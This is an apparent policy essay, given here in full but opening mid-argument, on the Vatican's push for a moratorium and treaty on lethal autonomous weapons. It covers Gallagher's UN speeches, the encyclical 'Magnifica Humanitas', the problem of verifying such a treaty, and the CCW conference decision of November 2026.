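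A better reply is that armies can have much of the benefit while people still decide whether to attack. UNIDIR sees a use for AI in helping commanders estimate civilian harm before an attack. An army could go further and let software, which does not panic, block a strike when it detects civilians, while only a person could order one. This arrangement fits Gallagher's position, although he has not proposed it. It would not help where the radio link fails or an attack arrives too fast for anyone to respond.

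Gallagher's speech of 29 September offers another reply, although he did not apply it to AI. He said soldiers remain fully responsible for violations of humanitarian law, even when following orders, and he honoured those who had died defending the innocent. A general who wants to massacre a village needs soldiers who will do it, and some may refuse. Autonomous weapons would carry out the attack if their software allowed it, and the general's side controls the software. Arkin compares a well-programmed machine with a frightened soldier, but a treaty also has to deal with badly programmed machines and with governments that want them programmed badly.

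These arguments do not answer the objection in its strongest form, which supposes reliable evidence that autonomous weapons killed eight civilians in circumstances where soldiers killed ten. Gallagher told the Security Council that technology replacing human judgment in matters of life and death crosses "inviolable boundaries that must never be breached". On that principle, he would have to reject the weapons and accept the two additional deaths. Many people accept comparable losses in other fields, for example by refusing to let doctors kill one patient to save several. But the additional deaths would still count against his position, and he does not acknowledge this in these speeches.

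### Whether existing law is enough

Russia has argued for years in the Geneva talks that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, and the United States has also preferred measures short of a treaty. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists the law's existing duties to distinguish military targets from civilians, keep harm proportionate and take feasible precautions before each attack. The parties to the CCW have affirmed that autonomous weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command. American policy requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

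*Warfare* also responds to the worry that nobody would be accountable. A machine cannot have the guilty mind that criminal law usually requires, but courts can hold the person who decided to use it responsible. This argument is persuasive when an operator sends a weapon with a known fault into a crowded market. It is weaker when the tests had gone well and the operator had good reason to think an area was empty, but the software mistook a school bus for a troop carrier. Prosecutors might then find no one with a guilty mind, though the state could still owe compensation.

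Existing law also mainly governs how attackers treat civilians and soldiers. It contains no explicit rule that a person must choose each target, which is the rule Gallagher wants. The Holy See drew this distinction in its May 2025 statement, describing human control as a moral responsibility as well as a matter of legal accountability. A government can change its own policy on human judgment at any time, and a treaty would make that harder.

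Defenders of existing law are right that new wording may not add much. "Meaningful" control is hardly more precise than "appropriate" judgment, and governments could sign a treaty containing either phrase and carry on as before. A treaty would improve on the present law only if it included the kind of limits on targets, area and time that the drone would need.

### Distance, arms races and nuclear command

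In February, Gallagher supported his main argument by quoting Francis's peace message on how remote control of weapons dulls people's sense of the devastation. *Antiqua et nova* adds that autonomous weapons make war more viable, which conflicts with the principle that war must be a last resort. *The AI Risk Spectrum* refers to studies suggesting that countries are more willing to start a conflict when they can send autonomous systems instead of troops.

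The quotation about distance is an odd fit because it describes remotely controlled weapons, which the Holy See has criticised but does not ask to place under a moratorium. Someone flying an armed drone may watch a target for hours and can find the killing hard to bear. Autonomy removes even that contact, so the argument applies more strongly to LAWS, but it does not justify a treaty that covers them but not remotely piloted drones.

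Gallagher's warning about an arms race concerns more than LAWS. He told the Security Council that putting AI into space systems and missile defences creates uncertainty and a danger of miscalculation. He did not explain how, but one danger familiar from the Cold War is that a country may build more missiles, or fire them earlier in a crisis, if it fears they will no longer get through.

He was most worried about nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, communications and procedures that leaders use to learn of an attack and order a response. Adding AI to these systems, he said, brings "new unknown risks" beyond those of deterrence. A month later, in its delegation's statement of 21 October, the Holy See (2025) warned more concretely that these technologies shorten the time for decisions, reduce human oversight and make errors more likely.

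The danger exists even if no machine can launch a weapon. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. An officer with a more sophisticated system might see a high-confidence assessment drawn from many sensors and have no way to check it in the few minutes available. He would formally be in control but have little basis for disagreeing with the assessment.

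UNRIC quotes Secretary-General Guterres as saying that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, any decision to use them "must rest with humans — not machines". That rule would forbid automatic launch but not software that advises the person deciding. Gallagher's warning covers both, although he proposed no rule for either. The Holy See regards every use of nuclear weapons as immoral, which makes its position awkward. It can want a human to decide because a human may refuse, but it would still consider a launch ordered by a human immoral.

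### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Gallagher makes a moral judgment about autonomous weapons and then asks for a treaty. His approach to nuclear weapons is similar. On 29 September he said that using them is always disproportionate and therefore immoral, and that nothing can justify possessing them. He asked states to carry out the existing treaties, rebuild trust, and move money from arms to development.

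Gallagher objects to nuclear and autonomous weapons on different grounds. He condemns nuclear weapons for their destructive power, citing more than 12,000 warheads with the power of over 100,000 Hiroshima bombs. An autonomous drone may carry a few kilograms of explosive and hit exactly what it aims at, but he objects to how it selects its target. He also condemns possessing nuclear weapons, whereas his proposed moratorium covers the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons systems, so a government could keep the ones it already has.

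The argument about money also applies poorly to autonomous weapons. Gallagher put world military spending in 2024 at $2.72 trillion, and modernising nuclear arsenals takes a noticeable share of it. But autonomy is largely software, which an army can copy onto thousands of cheap drones. An army that gave it up might even spend more, if it then needed more pilots or more expensive weapons.

Trust is the largest difference, because nuclear treaties do not rely on trust alone. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range weapons, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a more precise check under an earlier treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but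 not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside but carried different warheads, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace to distinguish a permitted computation from a forbidden one. A drone poses the same difficulty on a smaller scale. An inspector could take it apart and find a camera, a processor, a radio and a warhead, but a human-controlled drone needs all of these too. Even if she read the code and found that it required an operator's approval, the army could install a different version after she left.

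*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) summarises a more general explanation, by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, of why such agreements are rare. They argue that inspections open enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets, so governments sometimes prefer an arms race. Vaynman and Volpe add that this problem depends on how far a technology has both civilian and military uses. AI is a difficult case because the software that helps a delivery drone avoid pedestrians has much in common with software that could help a weapon find people.

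Chemical weapons are a more encouraging precedent. Many of the ingredients also have ordinary industrial uses, but inspectors visit declared sites, test samples and audit trade records, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes. The treaty also lets one government demand a surprise inspection of another, but no government has ever used that power, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). That paper adds that the ban on biological weapons has no formal verification and has been notoriously violated. Lethal autonomous weapons are closer to biological weapons than to chemical ones in that they are easy to copy and hide.

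In February 2026 Monsignor Pacho, speaking for the Holy See at the Conference on Disarmament, urged states to look for ways to verify how countries use emerging weapons, according to Nhip Cau Tam Giao's *Holy See*. Checking use is more promising than checking development. Armies could keep tamper-resistant records of who approved each strike and show them to investigators after a suspicious attack. A government could still falsify or withhold these records, and wreckage rarely shows whether an operator approved the target.

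A moratorium might therefore restrain governments that keep their promises and give an advantage to those that do not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that even people who object to autonomous weapons must ask whether it is ethical to give them up alone. Gallagher's moral argument does not depend on reciprocity. If it is wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, an enemy's doing so does not make it right, just as an enemy's use of torture does not justify torture. That is a consistent answer for the Holy See, which has no army to put at risk. But a country under attack whose drones keep losing their radio links could lose soldiers and territory by following it.

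## The Vatican's AI diplomacy in 2026 and how it has been received

Pope Leo XIV presented his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on protecting the human person in the age of AI, at the Vatican on 25 May 2026. An encyclical is one of the most authoritative documents a pope can issue, and Vatican diplomats had previously relied mostly on lesser texts, such as Francis's peace message and his G7 speech. Within a month they were quoting the encyclical at the UN, and in November they used its wording in a paper for the Geneva conference on autonomous weapons.

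### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo wrote that no one may delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes" and that the decision must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) presents this, mostly correctly, as a continuation of the Church's earlier position.

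The word "self-aware", however, suggests that people must also know they are deciding whether someone dies. An officer who approves forty targets an hour from a software-generated list is formally in control of every strike, but may have stopped thinking of each approval as a decision. Leo ruled out automated processes as well as opaque ones, so a manufacturer could not meet his standard just by making its software easier to inspect.

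He wanted responsibility "clearly defined at every stage", from the people who design a system to those who rely on it. That would help if software mistook a school bus for a troop carrier and prosecutors found no one with a guilty mind. If the rules had required the developer to test the software on buses and the commander to check the area for schools, investigators could ask which of them had failed. Governments would still have to agree on how to divide those duties.

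Leo argued that people must examine any AI system's design, and the view of the person and society built into its data, as well as whether it is used for good or bad purposes. Suppose a hospital ranks patients by need using software trained on past medical spending, because the programmers had no better records of illness. Patients who could never afford much care will rank too low, even though nobody at the hospital means them harm.

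### The statements at the UN

On 19 June the Holy See's delegation in New York quoted that argument to the co-chairs of the UN's new scientific panel on AI, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The Holy See (2026) welcomed the panel's task of producing evidence-based assessments, and called rigorous assessment an act of responsibility rather than an obstacle to progress. It also warned that technology was moving faster than rules and safeguards.

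The panel can do only part of what the delegation hoped for. It could measure how often a hospital's software ranks sick patients too low, but it cannot settle scientifically whether the hospital should first treat the sickest patients or those it can help most. The delegation did not ask for a treaty or a new institution, or mention weapons, which are outside the panel's remit.

In July, a Vatican diplomat told governments at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that robust governance was necessary, according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for ‘robust governance’ of AI*. The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI* reports a similar appeal from the pope that month.

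The Vatican also held a three-day summit on AI security risks. On 16 July, the final day, experts signed a declaration on limits for AI and nuclear arms (Catholic World Report, *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration on limits for AI*, 2026). This Rome declaration is separate from the Rome Call of 2020. It expresses the signatories' views and does not bind any government.

The Holy See's main statement on weapons in the first half of 2026 came in February, before the encyclical, when Monsignor Daniel Pacho told the Conference on Disarmament that states should immediately establish a moratorium on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons systems. He argued that when such weapons become the combatants, moral judgment disappears along with "the burden of responsibility", which makes war more likely. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026)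 quotes him as regretting that force was replacing a diplomacy that "seeks consensus among all parties". In the same speech he complained that the Conference had lost its purpose through stalemate, which its consensus rule makes likely. He left the Holy See's view of consensus as unclear as Gallagher and Parolin had in 2021.

Archbishop Gabriele Caccia, who used to represent the Holy See at the UN in New York, had become its nuncio to the United States by September. Catholic Standard's *At Georgetown University dialogue, future of artificial intelligence* reports that he discussed AI and Catholic social teaching in Washington on 9 September. His new post puts him in closer contact with a government that opposes a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

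### Gallagher's part in 2026

Gallagher gave the Holy See's speech to the Conference on Disarmament in 2021 and 2025. The 2026 speaker, Pacho, is the undersecretary for multilateral affairs in Gallagher's section, so the change does not suggest that the office had lost interest.

Press coverage of the year's main Vatican statements on AI quotes Leo, Pacho and the Holy See's delegations, but not Gallagher. He may have raised the subject on his visits abroad or in private meetings with ministers. In October, Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat rues AI integration into nuclear weapons amid rising rhetoric* described "a leading Vatican diplomat" as particularly troubled by the renewed prominence of nuclear weapons in military doctrine. This could be Gallagher, who had given the Security Council a similar warning about AI in nuclear command the year before. But it could equally be Parolin or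 one of the nuncios, so the article is not evidence of what Gallagher said.

### The appeals before the Geneva conference

In August, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, jointly renewed their 2023 call for governments to adopt prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons. They said the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", referring to machines targeting humans autonomously. They described the CCW review conference in November as the "clearest path available" to negotiations on a binding treaty.

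Leo added his own appeal on 30 October, speaking at the Vatican to a meeting on the future of AI. The Pontifical Academy for Life ran the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports that he encouraged the states going to Geneva to "take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons". The article does not mention him requesting a moratorium.

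Leo used "disarmed" to mean more than keeping AI out of weapons. *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports his warning that a person on a target list or in a border control database risks becoming a mere data point. He asked for "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. For lethal force, the encyclical used the stronger word "control". Oversight can include review after the fact, which allows a judge to correct a mistaken refusal at the border a week later but cannot reverse deaths from a missile strike.

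Leo also rejected proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood. He thought such a status would obscure human responsibility and leave victims to confront "a faceless entity". If a weapon had that status, a government could blame it for harm done in war.

Pope Leo said the world already knows many of the ethical principles and now needs effective international institutions to put them into practice. His hosts at the Pontifical Academy for Life had launched the Rome Call, a voluntary list of principles, six years earlier. Leo wanted people to be able to examine decisions about AI, challenge them and obtain remedies for harm. That is closer to a regulator with a complaints procedure than to the organisation Gallagher proposed in 2023, which would mainly have helped countries share scientific knowledge.

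### The Holy See's position paper

The position paper that the Holy See submitted to the review conference repeats the encyclical's demand for "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", according to Angelus News' *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026). Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the position paper's main request, a moratorium on developing and using LAWS, with "a clear and specific prohibition" on any that target human beings or can be expected to cause accidental human casualties.

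This is more precise than anything Gallagher had asked for in his UN speeches. It implies that some autonomous weapons could be lawful once the moratorium ended, such as a ship's gun that shoots down missiles over open sea or an underwater drone that destroys mines.

The loitering munition that searches a zone for military vehicles is harder to classify, because those vehicles usually have crews. If the ban on targeting human beings covers only weapons that recognise people, it does not cover this one. The ban on accidental casualties may not cover it either, because killing a tank's crew is not an accident. The Holy See is very unlikely to intend that result, so a treaty using its wording would need to specify that attacking a crewed vehicle counts as targeting the people inside.

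The rule on accidental casualties is stricter than humanitarian law, which permits an attack that will probably kill civilians if their deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage. The Holy See's wording would allow no expected accidental deaths, so armies could use autonomous weapons in very few places on land. Because the same drone might endanger nobody at sea but dozens of people in a city, negotiators would also have to decide whether to ban the drone itself or only its use near people.

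The paper also warns that opposing algorithms could interact in unforeseen ways and set off "a rapid and uncontrollable escalation". For example, two countries might patrol a border with drones set to return fire. One drone misidentifies a flare as an attack and fires, the other side's drones respond, and both countries lose aircraft before either commander has read a report. A government that rejects the Holy See's view of moral judgment could still accept this argument, which rests only on the premise that nobody wants to start a war by mistake.

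### The decision of 21 November

Before the conference, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* whether it would be another missed opportunity. The conference was due to end on Friday 20 November, but governments did not reach agreement until Saturday.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules to limit or prevent killing by machines without human control or accountability. As a full party to the convention, the Holy See could have joined them, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) does not list it among the sponsors.

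About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on a short timetable, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. The convention has 128 parties, so if all of those 100 countries belong to it, more than three-quarters of its members wanted binding rules. That was not enough, because the convention makes decisions by consensus.

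The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. They did not commit to making it legally binding, as ABC News reported.

| | A pause during the talks | Permanent rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gallagher at the Security Council, September 2025 | Immediate moratorium on development or use | A binding treaty that keeps decisions over life and death under human control |
| Leo XIV, 30 October 2026 | None in Silverman's account | Concrete steps toward a ban |
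| Holy See position paper, November 2026 | Moratorium on development and use | A ban on LAWS that target people or can be expected to kill or injure them by accident |
| Conference decision, 21 November 2026 | None | A text by 2028, with its legal force undecided |

The conference did not act on Gallagher's request for a moratorium, and it partly met his other request. Governments agreed to develop rules, after failing to agree on this in 2021, but any party can still block the result in 2028 or insist that it be voluntary. The Holy See had wanted a treaty prohibiting LAWS by 2026, and that deadline has passed.

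The lack of a moratorium may matter more than the delay. Activists say that armies have so far used drones that can strike on their own in only a few cases. A pause would do the most good now, because an army can cancel a plan more easily than it can withdraw a weapon its units depend on. By 2028, more governments in the talks may have autonomous weapons they want to keep.

The United States wants fewer restrictions on developing autonomous weapons, according to ABC News, but the agreement does not rule out the binding rules that the United States opposed. Crux reported that in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the American armed forces to "more fully incorporate AI and Autonomy" into planning, tactics and experiments.

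Russia has also resisted binding rules, and Reuters concluded that this opposition weakened the outcome. The campaign groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction but also accused the United States of blocking stronger language.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters it was disappointing but "could have been much worse". Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, said states had decided it was enough "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

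### Support and criticism

Campaigners for a treaty treat the Vatican as an ally. The day after Leo presented the encyclical, Human Rights Watch asked undecided states to consider the views of the Vatican, other countries and civil society. Before the 2021 review conference, Jonathan Frerichs of Pax Christi, a Catholic peace movement, told Catholic Review, "The Holy See has said it as well as anybody." The Arms Control Association also praised the encyclical in its headline, *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical* (2026). Nass (2026), in *Machines must never decide over life and death*, supported the Vatican's call for a ban during the conference itself, arguing that a machine has no conscience and does not understand human dignity.

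Most of this praise comes from people who already wanted strict rules. Human Rights Watch co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, and Tegmark's institute had just organised a meeting with the Vatican. Their support shows that the Holy See belongs to a coalition, but it is weak evidence that the Holy See has changed anyone's mind.

Some Catholics are uneasy. Albert (2026), in *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI*, describes the two identities closest to him as on opposite sides of "a moral and spiritual battlefield". A critic of the moratorium could cite the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its doctrine, which says that defending others can be a grave duty, as well as a right, for those responsible for their lives. The defence minister of a small country facing a larger army could argue that giving up autonomous weapons would mean failing in that duty.

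The Catechism also limits how a country may defend itself, and condemns the indiscriminate destruction of cities even when the cause is just. Catholics on both sides can therefore agree that a country may fight back, but disagree about whether it may let a machine choose whom to kill. The position paper narrows the disagreement. Once the moratorium ended, the minister could still use automatic defences against missiles, where human reactions are often too slow, but could not send out drones to hunt soldiers.

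Another objection is that the Holy See has moral standing but no army, no AI industry and no vote in the General Assembly, so it is asking other governments to give up something it will never need. It would indeed give up less than they would, but for the same reason it is hard to suspect it of seeking a military advantage. In Geneva, the Holy See can withhold consensus just as the United States or Russia can. It could use this power to block a weak text, but would still have to persuade other states to accept a stronger one.

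Very little of this commentary concerns Gallagher. Human Rights Watch credited Leo and Francis with years of appeals but did not mention Gallagher or his 2023 speech. The Associated Press report on the conference, which ABC News carried, names Leo, but not Gallagher, among those who urged quick action.

### Signs of influence

The public accounts of the November decision do not show that the Holy See influenced it. The best evidence would be a government that changed its position and named the Holy See as a reason. The accounts mention no such government, no testimony from negotiators that Vatican diplomats brokered a compromise, and no distinctive Vatican wording in an agreed text. The Associated Press presents Leo as one voice among many and does not credit him with any part of the result.

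Neither the order of events nor the level of support for a treaty proves much about the Vatican's influence. Guterres and the Red Cross first made their joint appeal in October 2023, nine days after Gallagher's speech to the General Assembly, but Guterres had already called for a treaty that July. Human Rights Watch counted 130 states in favour of a binding instrument in May 2026, but it published that figure the day after Leo presented the encyclical, too soon for the encyclical to have had much effect.

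The list of countries that proposed negotiations is more suggestive, since six of the seven, all but New Zealand, have historically Catholic populations. But four of them, Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico, also led the push for the nuclear ban treaty, with Nigeria and South Africa. Their long history of disarmament diplomacy explains their position at least as well as anything the Vatican said.

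The text that governments draft by 2028 may be a better test of the Holy See's influence. Many governments and campaigners use phrases like "human control" and "human judgement", so nobody could trace those phrases to the Holy See. A requirement that control be "self-aware", or a ban on any weapon expected to cause accidental human casualties, would more strongly suggest its influence.
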